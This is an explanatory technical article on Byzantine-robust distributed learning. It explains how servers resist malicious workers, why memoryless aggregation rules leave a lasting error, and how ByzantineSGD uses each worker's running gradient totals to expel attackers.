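# Choosing honest workers by their past behaviour in Byzantine-robust distributed learning

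## Distributed training, Byzantine workers and the records a server can keep

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. A central server holds the model, and the other machines, called workers, compute how the model should change and send their results back. This lets engineers train on more data than one machine could process in a reasonable time, and it lets companies or phone owners contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. It also makes the model depend on messages that the server cannot easily check. A worker may have faulty hardware, a corrupted dataset or an owner who wants the training to fail.

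Byzantine-robust distributed learning is the study of training methods that still work when some workers send wrong or malicious messages. Many of these methods compare the messages within a single round and keep no record of them. Others keep a record of each worker across rounds and use it to decide whose messages to keep, weight or discard. They do this because a worker whose errors always point the same way may look unremarkable in any one round but stand out clearly over several hundred.

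### One round of training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, a long list of numbers x, to lower its loss, which measures how badly the model does on its data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the server moves x in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random sample. This stochastic gradient equals the true gradient plus noise that averages to zero.

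With a server and m workers, one round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current x to every worker.
2. Each worker draws a random sample of data, computes a stochastic gradient at x and returns it.
3. The server combines the m vectors into a single vector g. The function it uses is the aggregation rule, and in ordinary systems it is the plain average.
4. The server replaces x with x − γg, where γ is the step size, and the next round begins.

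*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard model, in which rounds are synchronous and the server counts a missing vector as zero. Averaging reduces noise because independent errors partly cancel, so the noise in the mean of m honest gradients is only 1/√m as large as in one worker's gradient.

Federated learning changes the second step. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for phones, whose slow connections make every round slow. The server sends the model to a random fraction of the workers, which this literature calls clients. Each client takes many gradient steps on its own data and returns the changed model. The server then averages these models, giving more weight to clients with more examples. If every client takes one step using all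 its data, the procedure becomes distributed gradient descent. A client's update is the difference between the model it received and the one it returned, and it therefore takes the place of the gradient.

Workers in a data centre can all sample from the same pool of data, so honest gradients differ only by noise. When clients hold their own data, honest updates also differ because one person's photographs or typing habits are unlike another's. A client with unusual data can therefore resemble an attacker.

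### Byzantine workers

An honest worker follows the protocol and sends a noisy but genuine estimate of the gradient, while a Byzantine worker may send anything. The term comes from distributed computing, where Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the "Byzantine generals problem" in 1982. It covers crashed processes as well as deliberate attackers.

The usual threat model is deliberately pessimistic. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) assume that Byzantine machines know the whole system and the learning algorithm, and can collude. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that these machines see the other workers' proposed vectors before choosing their own. Few real attackers know that much, but a guarantee that holds against such an opponent also holds for accidental faults, such as a broken disk.

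The server is trustworthy, and the Byzantine fraction, α, stays below one half. If half the workers agree on one answer and half on another, the server cannot tell from the messages which half to believe. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, state formally that an aggregation rule can have a finite worst-case error only if honest workers form a majority.

| Symbol | Meaning |
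|---|---|
| m | number of workers |
| α | fraction of workers that are Byzantine |
| b = αm | number of Byzantine workers |
| T | number of training rounds |
| V | hard bound on gradient noise: an honest gradient never lies farther than V from the true one |
| σ | standard deviation of gradient noise: the typical distance, with rare larger errors allowed |

Papers on federated learning often write n for m and f for b. The difference between V and σ is easy to overlook. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) assumes a hard bound, while Yin and colleagues' analysis of the median makes the weaker assumption of bounded variance and skewness. The hard bound is useful when a server expels workers at a fixed threshold, because without it one rare outlier could get an honest worker expelled.

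A plain average offers no protection against a Byzantine worker. If the model has a single parameter and three honest workers send 1, 2 and 3, their average is 2. An attacker who controls a fourth worker wants the average to be −10. The four numbers must then sum to −40, and the honest three sum to 6, so the fourth worker sends −46. The model moves five times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. Blanchard and colleagues prove the general case with the same subtraction: against any fixed weighted sum in which every weight is non-zero, one Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector it likes. They add that the server could cancel the attack by setting that worker's weight to zero. To do so, the server needs a way to tell which worker is Byzantine, such as a record of each worker's past behaviour.

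### Rules without memory

A memoryless rule uses only the current round's messages. Three of them recur throughout the literature.

The *coordinate-wise median* returns the middle value for each parameter separately. For −46, 1, 2 and 3, it returns 1.5, halfway between the two middle numbers.

The *trimmed mean* also works parameter by parameter. It drops the largest β fraction and the smallest β fraction of the values, then averages the rest. With β at one quarter, it drops −46 and 3 and again returns 1.5. Yin and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, both rules have a statistical error close to the best any method could achieve.

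*Krum*, from Blanchard and colleagues, treats each worker's message as a whole vector. It scores each vector by the sum of squared distances to its m − b − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the vector with the lowest score. It counts only near neighbours to guard against collusion. If the score included the distances to all vectors, all but one of the Byzantine workers could send very remote vectors, moving the overall centre away from the honest group, and the last could send exactly that centre and be selected. Krum's guarantee requires m > 2b + 2, so tolerating even one Byzantine worker takes at least five workers in total. If a fifth, honest worker sending 5 joins the example, the value 2 scores 1 + 1 = 2, the value −46 scores 4,513, and Krum returns 2. A variant called MultiKrum averages several low-scoring vectors. Practitioners had long preferred it to Krum based on experiments, and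 Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that it is robust.

All three rules handle −46 easily, but smaller false values are harder. Yin and colleagues point out that moderate values from a few machines are difficult to detect and can still do significant damage. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule by the worst squared distance between its output and the honest average, relative to the spread among honest vectors, and show that this ratio is at least b/(m − 2b) for every rule. With ten workers, this minimum is 1/3 if two are Byzantine and 2 if four are. Because a memoryless server starts afresh each round, an attacker can cause this error repeatedly.

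Krum and the trimmed mean have a further weakness: they need the number of Byzantine workers, b, which the server does not know and must guess as b̂. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) analysed the effect of a wrong guess in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. Guessing too low can ruin the result. If two workers send −46 and the trimmed mean drops only one value from each end, the other −46 stays in the average. Guessing too high is safer, but the best achievable error then grows in proportion to b̂/(m − b − b̂). For twenty workers, two of them Byzantine, this ratio is 0.125 when the guess is right, 0.5 when the server allows for six and 1 when it allows for nine. These figures show the trend but do not predict the actual error, because the upper and lower bounds in the proof differ by a factor of 84. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median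 (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors) do not need a guess.

Random selection of clients makes guessing b harder still, because b then changes from round to round. *DROP* (2025) considers a federation in which 40 per cent of clients are malicious and the server draws 20 clients each round. On average eight of the 20 are malicious, but the number varies, and *DROP* uses a probability bound to suggest that attackers will hold the majority in about a third of rounds. That looks too high. A direct binomial calculation gives roughly 13 per cent for a strict majority, or about a quarter if ties count. Even at 13 per cent, a rule that follows the majority would follow the attackers in about one round out of eight, and the messages from that round would not reveal it. *DROP* uses a reputation mechanism for this reason.

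### What a record contains and what it is for

A record is whatever the server stores about one worker from earlier rounds. The richest kind is a sum of the worker's past gradients, which takes no more memory than a single gradient however long the training lasts. Alistarh and colleagues average each machine's gradients across rounds, and contrast this with the approach of Yin and colleagues, who average gradients within a round and compare the results across machines. FoolsGold, the defence in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), also keeps summed updates, but uses them to detect sybils, which are multiple identities controlled by one attacker. It identifies sybils by how closely their sums resemble one another.

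Other records are far smaller. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) keeps two running counts per participant, one of good outcomes and one of bad, and gives old evidence less weight over time. A reputation score reduces past conduct to one number. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) bases its score on how consistently a client performs, how anomalous its updates look and how it behaves over time, including its attendance. Attendance is the weakest evidence of honesty among these, because an honest phone can miss rounds when its battery runs out, while an attacker can attend every round.

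The most drastic way a server can use a worker's record is to exclude the worker. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019) estimates the quality of each client's updates over time and blocks clients that systematically send bad ones, which also reduces communication. A gentler use is to give some workers less weight. FoolsGold lowers the learning rate of clients that look like sybils, and Younesi and colleagues include trusted clients fully, suspicious ones partly and untrusted ones not at all.

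The third use of the record is to affect which clients the server invites to train, before they send any update. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025), every client begins with a reputation of 1, and a higher reputation means a better chance of selection. If the model's average loss rises by more than 25 per cent after a round, the server restores the earlier model and multiplies the reputation of everyone who trained in that round by 0.85. After an acceptable round, it multiplies the participants' reputations by 1.2, up to the maximum of 1. Innocent clients therefore lose reputation at first along with the attacker, and regain it later. In a small test with twelve clients, one of them a crude attacker that sent random noise, the model still reached an accuracy near 80 per cent, about what it achieved with no attacker. With these settings, one good round more than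 reverses the penalty for one bad round (0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02), so an attacker who spoiled only every second round would never fall below 0.85 for long.

To use a worker's record, the server must recognise the worker when it returns. Whether it can depends on the setting, as Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) explain in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. Machines in a data centre have names and take part round after round. So do the clients in cross-silo learning, where typically between 2 and 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together. In cross-device learning there may be billions of phones, the server has no client identifiers, and a given phone will probably join a training task only once. McMahan and colleagues even counted anonymity as an advantage, because averaging does not require knowing where an update came from and clients could therefore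 send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor. A server that accepts anonymous updates cannot link them to a worker's record. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) recommends algorithms that carry client state for cross-silo training, because most clients there join most rounds.

Surveys have begun to treat these defences as a separate group. Wei and Liu (2024), in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*, divide Byzantine-robust aggregation into two categories. The first is removing untrustworthy updates, as Krum and the trimmed mean do, and they warn that a server which removes too much loses the diversity of its clients' data. The second is selecting honest clients by their "historical participation records", with three examples: ByzantineSGD, the algorithm of Alistarh and colleagues; Zeno (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019); and GAAvernor (Pan and colleagues, 2020). ByzantineSGD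 accumulates each worker's gradients and GAAvernor learns from past interactions with the workers, so both depend on history, though on much more than whether a worker took part. Zeno, as the survey describes it, scores and ranks the candidate gradients it currently has, which requires no history.

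## Why rules that ignore the past leave a lasting error

A memoryless rule can limit the error that Byzantine workers cause in one round, but it cannot stop them from causing the same error again in the next. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) exploited this weakness to get past the main defences of the time. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, then proved that a whole class of algorithms has this weakness and, on some training problems, keeps an error that more training does not remove.

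### A small shift in every round

The defences of the time looked for messages far from the rest, so Baruch and colleagues made the false messages look ordinary. The colluding workers all send the same vector, which lies slightly to one side of the centre of the honest messages and well within their scatter. When all workers sample from the same pool of data, the attackers can estimate this scatter from their own gradients, without seeing anyone else's messages. On any one parameter, some honest values lie farther from the centre than the attackers' value, so a rule that discards extreme values can discard honest ones and keep the false ones.

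Over many rounds, the honest workers' errors largely cancel, while the attacker's shift accumulates. Suppose one worker's noise has a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker adds a shift of 0.2 per round. After 25 rounds the shifts add up to 5, which is also the typical size of the summed noise. After 400 rounds they add up to 80, while the summed noise is typically about 20. If the server uses only one round at a time, the shift is always 0.2 and the noise is always 1.

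The shift moves the model away from the minimum until the true gradient cancels the shift. If the loss is ½μx², its gradient is μx, so a constant shift of size s in the aggregated gradient holds x at a distance s/μ from the minimum. The loss there is s²/(2μ) above its minimum value, and further rounds do not lower it.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 51 workers, about a fifth of them corrupt. A shift of one standard deviation cut accuracy by 66 per cent under Krum, 45 per cent under the trimmed mean and 52 per cent under Bulyan, a rule that combines the two. These must be proportional falls, since the model reached only 59.6 per cent without an attack. Plain averaging did best, with a fall of 28 per cent, because the honest workers diluted the shift to a fifth of its size. Krum did worst because it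 returns a single worker's vector, and a vector that is slightly wrong in every parameter can lie closer to the others than an honest vector that is far out in a few. Averaging is still no defence, since one worker sending −46 would ruin the result.

### Permutation invariance and Theorem II

Karimireddy and colleagues define the vulnerable class as *permutation-invariant* algorithms, whose output stays the same however each round's messages are shuffled among the workers, even if the shuffle differs from round to round. Suppose three workers send 1, 2 and 9 in one round and 2, 1 and 9 in the next. The third worker has sent 9 twice, which may be suspicious. If the second round's messages were 9, 1 and 2 instead, two different workers would have sent a 9 once each. A permutation-invariant algorithm must produce the same output for both histories.

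Every memoryless rule belongs to this class, including the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Some algorithms with memory also belong to it. A server that stores every message it receives but discards the senders' names is still permutation-invariant, and so is one that averages its own past updates. None of these algorithms links a worker's messages from different rounds.

Theorem II states what this costs. Take any permutation-invariant algorithm and run it for t rounds with m workers, a fraction δ of them Byzantine (δ is the paper's letter for α). If δm ≥ 4(1 + ln t), there is a training problem on which the expected loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times

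δσ²/μ.

Here μ is the strong convexity of the loss, a lower limit on how sharply it curves upward. For the loss ½μx², the curvature is exactly μ. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so training longer does not reduce it. Flatter losses, with smaller μ, allow larger errors.

The argument has five steps:

1. The server learns about the loss only from the workers' messages.
2. Honest noise averages to zero and has variance at most σ², but it may have any shape, including rare large values.
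3. Some pair of training problems has different minima but produces the same messages in every round, apart from who sends which. In one problem every worker is honest. In the other, a fraction δ is Byzantine.
4. A permutation-invariant algorithm ignores who sends which message, so it gives the same answer to both problems.
5. One answer cannot sit at two different minima. In at least one of the problems, it misses by at least half the gap between them.

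Everything turns on finding such a pair of problems, and a model with a single parameter x is enough.

### Two worlds with the same messages

Let δ = 0.1 and σ = μ = 1. In the *noisy world*, every worker is honest, but noise makes each one send x − 3.16 instead of x one time in ten. The number 3.16 is σ/√δ, which keeps the variance at 0.9, just within the limit of 1. In the *attacked world*, honest workers have no noise and always send x, while a fixed tenth of the workers always send x − 3.16.

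| | Noisy world | Attacked world |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine workers | none | a fixed tenth |
| Typical round | nine-tenths send x, one-tenth x − 3.16 | nine-tenths send x, one-tenth x − 3.16 |
| True gradient | x − 0.316 | x |
| Best value of x | 0.316 | 0 |
| Large messages per worker after 100 rounds | about 10 from every worker | 100 from a tenth of the workers, none from the rest |

The best values in the two worlds differ by σ√δ/μ = 0.316. Plain averaging settles at 0.316 in both worlds, and the median settles at 0 in both. Each rule is therefore right in one world and wrong in the other, where its loss is 0.316²/2 = 0.05 too high. The median is wrong in the world without attackers. A compromise at 0.158 has an excess loss of 0.0125 in both worlds, and any other value has a higher excess loss in at least one of them.

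As the last row of the table shows, a server that has counted each worker's large messages for 100 rounds can use those counts to determine immediately which world it is in.

In this simple version, the number of large messages can reveal which world is which, even without knowing who sent them. With 100 workers, that number varies around 10 with a standard deviation of 3 in the noisy world, but is exactly 10 every round in the attacked world. Karimireddy and colleagues remove this difference in their proof by having the Byzantine workers draw a random number each round from the noisy world's distribution, and that many of them send the large value. Ten attackers cannot imitate a round with eleven large messages, so the proof also makes large values rarer, with probability δ/6 instead of δ. By a direct binomial calculation, the count then exceeds ten about once in a million rounds, compared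 with about four rounds in ten at probability δ.

For δ = 0.1, the large message in the proof is x − 7.75 and the best values are 0.129 apart. This gap is the one in the simple example divided by √6, so it depends on σ, δ and μ in the same way. The paper gives the error as μ times the squared gap, σ²δ/(6μ), which is 0.0167 here. The simple example gives 0.1 by the same measure. The proof guarantees an excess loss of only about 0.001, because the loss contains a factor of one half, the answer can lie midway between the two minima, and the two worlds are certain to match only with probability one half. The theorem therefore establishes how the error depends on δ, σ and μ, but it is a poor guide to the size of the error in a real system.

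In this harder version, the two worlds can still be told apart by tracking which worker sent each message. Over 100 rounds of the noisy world, a typical worker sends one or two large messages, and about 19 of the 100 workers send none. In the attacked world, 90 workers send none and the ten attackers send about 17 each. Even if the attackers take turns, the large messages all come from the same ten workers.

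### The attack in practice

Karimireddy and colleagues also ran the Baruch attack on CIFAR-10, training ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, with 25 workers. Every robust rule they tried, including their own centred clipping, ended with accuracy well below that of plain averaging without attackers. Centred clipping starts from the previous round's result and limits how far each worker can move it.

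The paper shows these results as curves and gives no accuracy figures. Its main text reports five attackers, but its appendix reports eleven. The appendix gives a shift of about 1.06 standard deviations, which fits eleven, because its formula allows five attackers a shift of only about 0.25. If eleven is right, 44 per cent of the workers were Byzantine rather than 20 per cent, which makes the test much harsher.

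The theorem also does not formally cover this experiment. Its condition on m holds for only one round with five attackers and five rounds with eleven. A run of 1,000 rounds with δ = 0.1 would need 317 workers to meet the condition. However, the condition comes from a loose probability bound. A binomial calculation for 25 workers shows that five attackers would have an even chance of keeping up the two-world imitation for almost 5,000 rounds.

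Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that SGD with a robust aggregation rule and no momentum can keep an error of order κσ²/μ after arbitrarily many rounds. Here κ is the rule's worst squared error relative to the spread among honest workers, and Allouah and colleagues (2023) proved that it is at least b/(m − 2b). A rule with κ above this minimum can therefore leave a larger error than the Byzantine fraction alone would suggest. Ruan and colleagues' proof uses an aggregation rule designed to err as badly as κ allows, so it does not show that the median or Krum does equally badly.

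Their experiments include a practical counterpart of the noisy world. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 17 honest workers that held similar data and computed each gradient from one example. The robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, even though no worker was attacking. When each worker instead sent a running average of its own gradients (worker momentum), most of the gap disappeared.

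Tuning the server's settings does not remove the lasting error. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) derives an error bound with a term that no choice of step size or momentum coefficient can reduce. Part of that term is σ² times a coefficient for the rule's worst aggregation error. On MNIST, Krum's coefficient rises from 10.5 to 18 when the Byzantine fraction increases from 0.3 to 0.4.

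### Lowering the floor without records

The bound contains σ², so a server can also attack the problem by asking for less noisy gradients. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance by B. Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, measured the effect with eight workers training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They held the total amount of gradient computation fixed, so larger batches meant fewer updates. With the coordinate-wise median and the Baruch attack, final accuracy was:

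| Batch size per worker | No attack | Three of eight workers Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.30% | 33.11% |
| 64 | 91.79% | 55.66% |
| 128 | 90.43% | 66.38% |
| 256 | 89.84% | 82.47% |
| 512 | 87.27% | 83.25% |
| 1,024 | 84.06% | 80.94% |

Raising the batch size from 32 to 512 cuts the noise variance by a factor of 16 and raises accuracy under attack by 50 percentage points. Most of the damage therefore disappears without records, which is a serious objection to the claim that a server needs them in practice. However, the larger batch lowers accuracy by five points when nobody attacks, and the best result under attack is still nine points below the best result without one. Yang and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed amount of computation, the batch size that minimises their error bound grows with the fraction of Byzantine workers. Their workers already used momentum, so the poor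 results with small batches show that a moderate amount of averaging over time is not always enough. For the same reason, those results do not isolate what memoryless rules lose.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) describes both large batches and full gradients as inefficient for deep learning. Variance reduction is an alternative that takes less computation when each worker has a finite dataset. Each worker uses gradients from earlier steps to correct its current one, so the noise fades as training converges. In *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (2022), Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues with the first Byzantine-robust method of this kind, which combines such gradients with the geometric median. The method is consistent with Theorem II, because the theorem's error floor disappears if σ falls to zero. The workers store information from past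 steps, but the server keeps no record of any worker.

According to *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025), variance reduction can eliminate the error caused by noise (σ²), but some error remains if honest workers hold different data.

Another option is to accept the lasting error, which could be reasonable on an easy task with few attackers. When Baruch and colleagues had every worker shift its parameters by half a standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1 to 89.0 per cent on MNIST, but from 59.6 to 28.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. However, overall accuracy can hide targeted damage. In another MNIST test, 24 per cent of the workers used shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen pattern in the image. Under the trimmed mean, the model gave the attackers' chosen label to every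 image with that pattern, but still classified 95.3 per cent of normal images correctly, less than one percentage point below its usual score.

### What the theorem requires of a record

Theorem II is often cited as proof that better aggregation rules alone are insufficient, for example in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026). This is true if the server has only the workers' messages and cannot reduce their noise. But in the two-world example, a server with validation data could compute the loss at 0 and at 0.316 and choose the point with the lower loss, without knowing which worker sent which message.

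*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) lists further responses to the theorem. Some give the server extra information, for example by having several workers repeat the same computation or by checking workers at random. Others use history, through reputation or by filtering gradients. The paper also lists averaging messages within random groups and averaging each message with its nearest neighbours. Both can reduce the error, but neither uses the senders' identities, so the theorem still applies to them when they are used on their own.

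By the theorem, a server that relies on messages alone can avoid the lasting error only if it links messages to their senders in some way. The theorem does not guarantee that any particular record will work. An attendance record would be useless in the two-world example, because every worker takes part in every round of both worlds. A count of each worker's large messages would work in that example but would miss the Baruch attack, in which no message is large. A sum of each worker's gradients would work in both cases if the same workers stayed Byzantine long enough for their sums to stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the Byzantine workers could change every round, the lower bound would apply to every algorithm, with or without records.

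## Removing workers whose running totals drift: ByzantineSGD

ByzantineSGD keeps a running sum of each worker's gradients and excludes any worker whose sum moves too far from the others. Alistarh and colleagues introduced it in 2018, before anyone had proved that memoryless rules leave a lasting error. Karimireddy and colleagues later listed it among the few methods to which their lower bound does not apply, because its output depends on who sent each gradient. Its guarantee covers convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training could get stuck. On these losses, the error from Byzantine workers keeps shrinking during training.

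Large batches also average out noise, but within each round. Alistarh and colleagues calculate that to bring the loss within ε of its minimum this way, each worker would need about 1/ε² gradients per round for at least 1/ε rounds, or 1/ε³ in total. For ε = 0.01, that is a million gradients per worker. ByzantineSGD averages across rounds instead, with each worker computing one gradient per round. It needs at most on the order of 1/ε² gradients per worker, or 10,000 for the same ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

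### The algorithm

Before training, the server needs the number of rounds T, the hard noise bound V, an acceptable failure probability p, and a radius D that limits how far the minimum can lie from the starting point x_1. Ordinary SGD theory also needs such a limit to choose the step size.

For each worker i, the server keeps two running totals, which Alistarh and colleagues call estimation sequences:

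- B_i is the sum of all the gradients that worker i has sent. It is a vector with one entry per parameter.
- A_i is a single number. In round k, the server takes the inner product of the worker's gradient with x_k − x_1, the model's displacement from its starting point, and adds it to A_i. (An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.)

The thresholds use the quantity C = ln(16mT/p). All m workers start in the candidate good set, and each round then runs as follows:

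1. The server sends x_k to every worker, and every worker returns a gradient.
2. The server updates A_i and B_i for every worker.
3. It picks three reference values. A_med is the ordinary median of the numbers A_i. B_med is the total of any worker that has more than half of all the totals within 4V√(TC) of its own. g_med is any gradient from this round that has more than half of the round's gradients within 2V.
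4. It keeps a worker in the candidate good set only if A_i is within 4DV√(TC) of A_med, B_i is within 4V√(TC) of B_med, and the new gradient is within 4V of g_med. A worker that fails any of these tests never returns.
5. It adds up the gradients of the remaining workers, divides by m and moves the model in the opposite direction. If the new point is more than D from x_1, the server moves it back to the nearest point within that distance.

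The server can find a "vector median" such as B_med with little computation. It picks a worker at random and checks whether more than half of the totals lie close enough to that worker's. With high probability every honest worker passes this check, and honest workers form a majority, so the server needs at most two guesses on average. Krum, by contrast, compares every pair of workers in every round.

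The server tests the gradients before it updates the model, so it discards an extreme message such as −46 in the round it arrives. Unlike Krum and the trimmed mean, it does not need an estimate of the number of Byzantine workers. The thresholds depend on m but not on b, although the best step size depends on the Byzantine fraction. The server still divides by m after removing workers, which shortens the step. If it has removed 20 of 100 workers, the model moves 80 per cent as far as it would with the average of the remaining 80.

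### How far an honest total can stray

Let B* be the sum of the true gradients at all the points the model has visited. The server does not know B*, but every honest worker's total equals B* plus its accumulated noise. Each round adds a noise vector of length at most V. These vectors point in varying directions and partly cancel, so after T rounds their sum typically has length at most V√T. A worker that adds the same error of length s in every round ends up sT away from B*.

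To use this difference, the server needs to know how often an honest worker strays much farther than is typical. The rounds are not independent, because noise in one round moves the model and so affects every later gradient. Byzantine workers also influence the model's path. Alistarh and colleagues therefore rely on an inequality from 1994, which Pinelis (2012), in *Optimum bounds for the distributions of martingales in Banach spaces*, proves for sequences of this kind. It requires only that each noise vector averages to zero given everything that happened before. For noise vectors no longer than V, the probability that their sum is ever longer than r during T rounds is at most

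2 exp(−r²/(2TV²)).

An honest worker's running total therefore has at most a 2.2 per cent chance of ever being more than 3V√T from B*, and less than one chance in 100,000 of ever being more than 5V√T from it.

This bound does not depend directly on the number of parameters. In Alistarh and colleagues' comparison, the number of samples needed by the coordinate-wise median grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Model size can still affect the ByzantineSGD bound through V, which limits the length of the whole noise vector. If every entry is equally noisy, that length grows with the square root of the number of entries.

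In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network and tracked how far the running totals of one honest worker and one Byzantine worker were from the reference total. The honest worker's distance grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, while the Byzantine worker's grew linearly once its attack began.

### Setting the threshold

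With 100 workers and 10,000 rounds, the server checks B_i a million times, and each check of an honest worker could go wrong by chance. To keep the total risk below p, Alistarh and colleagues set the failure probability of each check at p/(8mT), which is about one in 800 million for p = 0.01. The logarithm C comes from this probability. With high probability, every honest B_i then stays within 2V√(TC) of B*, so any two honest totals are within 4V√(TC) of each other.

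For m = 100, V = 1 and p = 0.01, the published threshold for B_i works out as follows:

| Rounds T | Threshold for B_i | Threshold divided by T | Limit on distance from B*, divided by T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1,841 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 6,131 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,317 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The third column, 4V√(C/T), is roughly the largest constant shift that a worker could add in every round and still be in the candidate good set at the end. Training a hundred times longer, from 10,000 rounds to a million, makes this shift about nine times smaller.

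The last column is larger because the server measures distances from B_med rather than B*. More than half of the totals lie within 4V√(TC) of B_med, so at least one of them belongs to an honest worker, whose total is within 2V√(TC) of B*. B_med can therefore be up to 6V√(TC) from B*. The server only keeps workers within 4V√(TC) of B_med, but these can be up to 10V√(TC) from B*, so the proof has to use the larger bound.

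These thresholds are loose, which helps attackers. After 10,000 rounds an honest total is typically at most 100 from B*, while the threshold is 1,841. The threshold is also the same in every round, so a worker with a constant shift of 0.5 stays until about round 3,700. The bound on honest workers holds at every round t with √t in place of √T, so a server could use a threshold that grows with √t and remove the same worker at about round 1,360. The fixed threshold also doesn't need the T inside the logarithm, because Pinelis's inequality already covers the largest sum over all rounds. Removing the T lowers the threshold from 1,841 to about 1,385.

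### When a Byzantine worker supplies the median

Alistarh and colleagues state that honest totals also lie within 4V√(TC) of B_med, so no honest worker fails the test. This is true if B_med belongs to an honest worker, but can be false if it belongs to a Byzantine one.

Suppose the threshold is 4 and the model has one parameter. Measured from B*, four honest workers have totals of −0.1, four have totals of 0.1, and two colluders have totals of 4. Six of the ten totals (the four at 0.1 and the colluders' own two) lie within 4 of each colluder's total, so the server can choose either colluder's total as B_med. If it does, the four honest workers at −0.1 are 4.1 away from B_med, and the server permanently removes them. All ten workers' totals qualify as B_med, so a server that chooses at random picks a colluder's total in about one round out of five. Removing the colluders would not help, because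 the published algorithm chooses B_med from all m workers, including those already removed from the candidate good set.

Doubling the removal threshold to 8V√(TC) closes the gap, because an honest total is at most 2V√(TC) from B* and B* is at most 6V√(TC) from B_med, which puts the honest total at most 8V√(TC) from B_med. Later algorithms already use this ratio. Allen-Zhu and colleagues remove a worker only at twice the distance they use to choose the median. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, use the same ratio in their median-filtered mean, an aggregation rule that averages the vectors near a representative one. They trace this rule back to ByzantineSGD.

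With the doubled threshold, every honest worker stays in the candidate good set throughout training with probability at least 1 − p, or 99 per cent in the example. However, attackers can also deviate further without being removed. The threshold divided by T becomes 0.37 at 10,000 rounds and 0.04 at a million, and a worker that passes can be 14V√(TC) from B* instead of 10V√(TC). Only the constants in the convergence rate change.

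### Why a sum of gradients is not enough

A Byzantine worker can do damage without changing its sum of gradients. Suppose the model starts at its minimum, and noise keeps it one unit above that point for half the rounds and one unit below for the other half. The worker sends a gradient that is 0.5 too low when the model is above and 0.5 too high when it is below. Because the server moves against the gradient, both errors push the model farther from the minimum. The errors cancel in B_i, the sum of gradients, but in A_i the server multiplies each one by the model's displacement from its starting point. The products, −0.5 × 1 and 0.5 × (−1), are both −0.5, so after 10,000 rounds A_i is wrong by 5,000. With D = V = 1, the threshold for A_i is 1,841, so the server removes the worker long before the end.

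The two totals together limit all the harm that matters for a convex loss. If x* is the minimum, convexity guarantees that the excess loss at x_k is at most the inner product of the true gradient with x_k − x*. An error e_k in a worker's gradient therefore matters through its inner product with x_k − x*. The server cannot calculate this, because it does not know x*. But it can go by way of the starting point, since x_k − x* = (x_k − x_1) + (x_1 − x*). Summed over all rounds,

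Σ e_k · (x_k − x*) = Σ e_k · (x_k − x_1) + (Σ e_k) · (x_1 − x*).

A_i is wrong by Σ e_k · (x_k − x_1), and B_i is wrong by Σ e_k. Because x_1 − x* is a fixed vector no longer than D, the worker's combined effect must be small if both totals are nearly right, wherever the minimum lies. Checking A_i alone would miss a constant error that a worker sends while the model is still close to x_1, because the error is multiplied by a displacement close to zero.

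Honest workers pass the test on A_i for the same reason that they pass the test on B_i. Each round adds noise of at most DV to A_i, so by Pinelis's inequality the total stays within 2DV√(TC) of its true value. Byzantine workers can't distort the reference value much here, because the median of a list of numbers always lies between two honest values when honest workers are a majority.

### What a surviving Byzantine worker can do

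A Byzantine worker can stay until the end of ByzantineSGD if it keeps its errors small enough or makes them cancel in both totals, but the algorithm limits the harm it can do. Under the published thresholds, its A_i can be wrong by at most 6DV√(TC) and its B_i by at most 10V√(TC). By the equation above, the combined harm is at most 16DV√(TC), or 20DV√(TC) with the doubled threshold. This bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the bound on the average harm per round shrinks towards zero.

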